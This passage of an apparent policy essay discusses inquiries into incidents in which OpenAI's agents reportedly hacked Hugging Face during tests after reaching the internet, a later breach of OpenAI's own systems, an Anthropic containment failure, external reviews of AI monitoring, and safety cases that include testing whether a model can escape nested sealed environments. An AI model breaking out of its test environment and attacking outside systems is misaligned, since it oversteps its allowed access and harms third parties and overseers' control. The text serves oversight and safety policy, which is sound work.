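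The Hugging Face inquiry was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact anything that was not public, though the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. METR wants future investigators to establish whether training caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

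Inspectors also learn secrets, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. In that review, OpenAI received a 61-page report but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not say independently what the company had redacted. This arrangement helps OpenAI fix its systems more than it reassures anyone else. A foreign government would probably want to help choose the inspectors. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol partly because it thought outside checks would hamper its defences, so governments may refuse the inspections that would reassure their rivals most.

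A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. For a cyber test, the company would list the ways the test could harm outsiders, explain what prevents each one, and provide evidence that those measures work. It would also state what would invalidate the argument. Someone with the power to stop the test would review the case before the test began and again after any surprise.

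OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. In August it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before going ahead with its largest training run (OpenAI). It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company (OpenAI). Neither measure is a full safety case, because OpenAI itself decides what evidence is enough.

A written safety case would probably have helped with the Hugging Face tests. It would have rested on the claim that agents could not reach the internet, which observations in May had already shown to be false. Requiring a review of the case before tests resumed in July might have prevented the attack. Anthropic's failure would have been harder to prevent this way, because Anthropic and its partner both believed the environment was sealed. A safety case would have exposed the mistake only if someone had tested the seal.

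Testers can gather evidence for an AI safety case by placing one sealed environment inside another and asking a model to escape from the inner one. Nobody has an equivalent test for a mirror bacterium, because making the bacterium to test containment would create the danger that the safety case was supposed to rule out.
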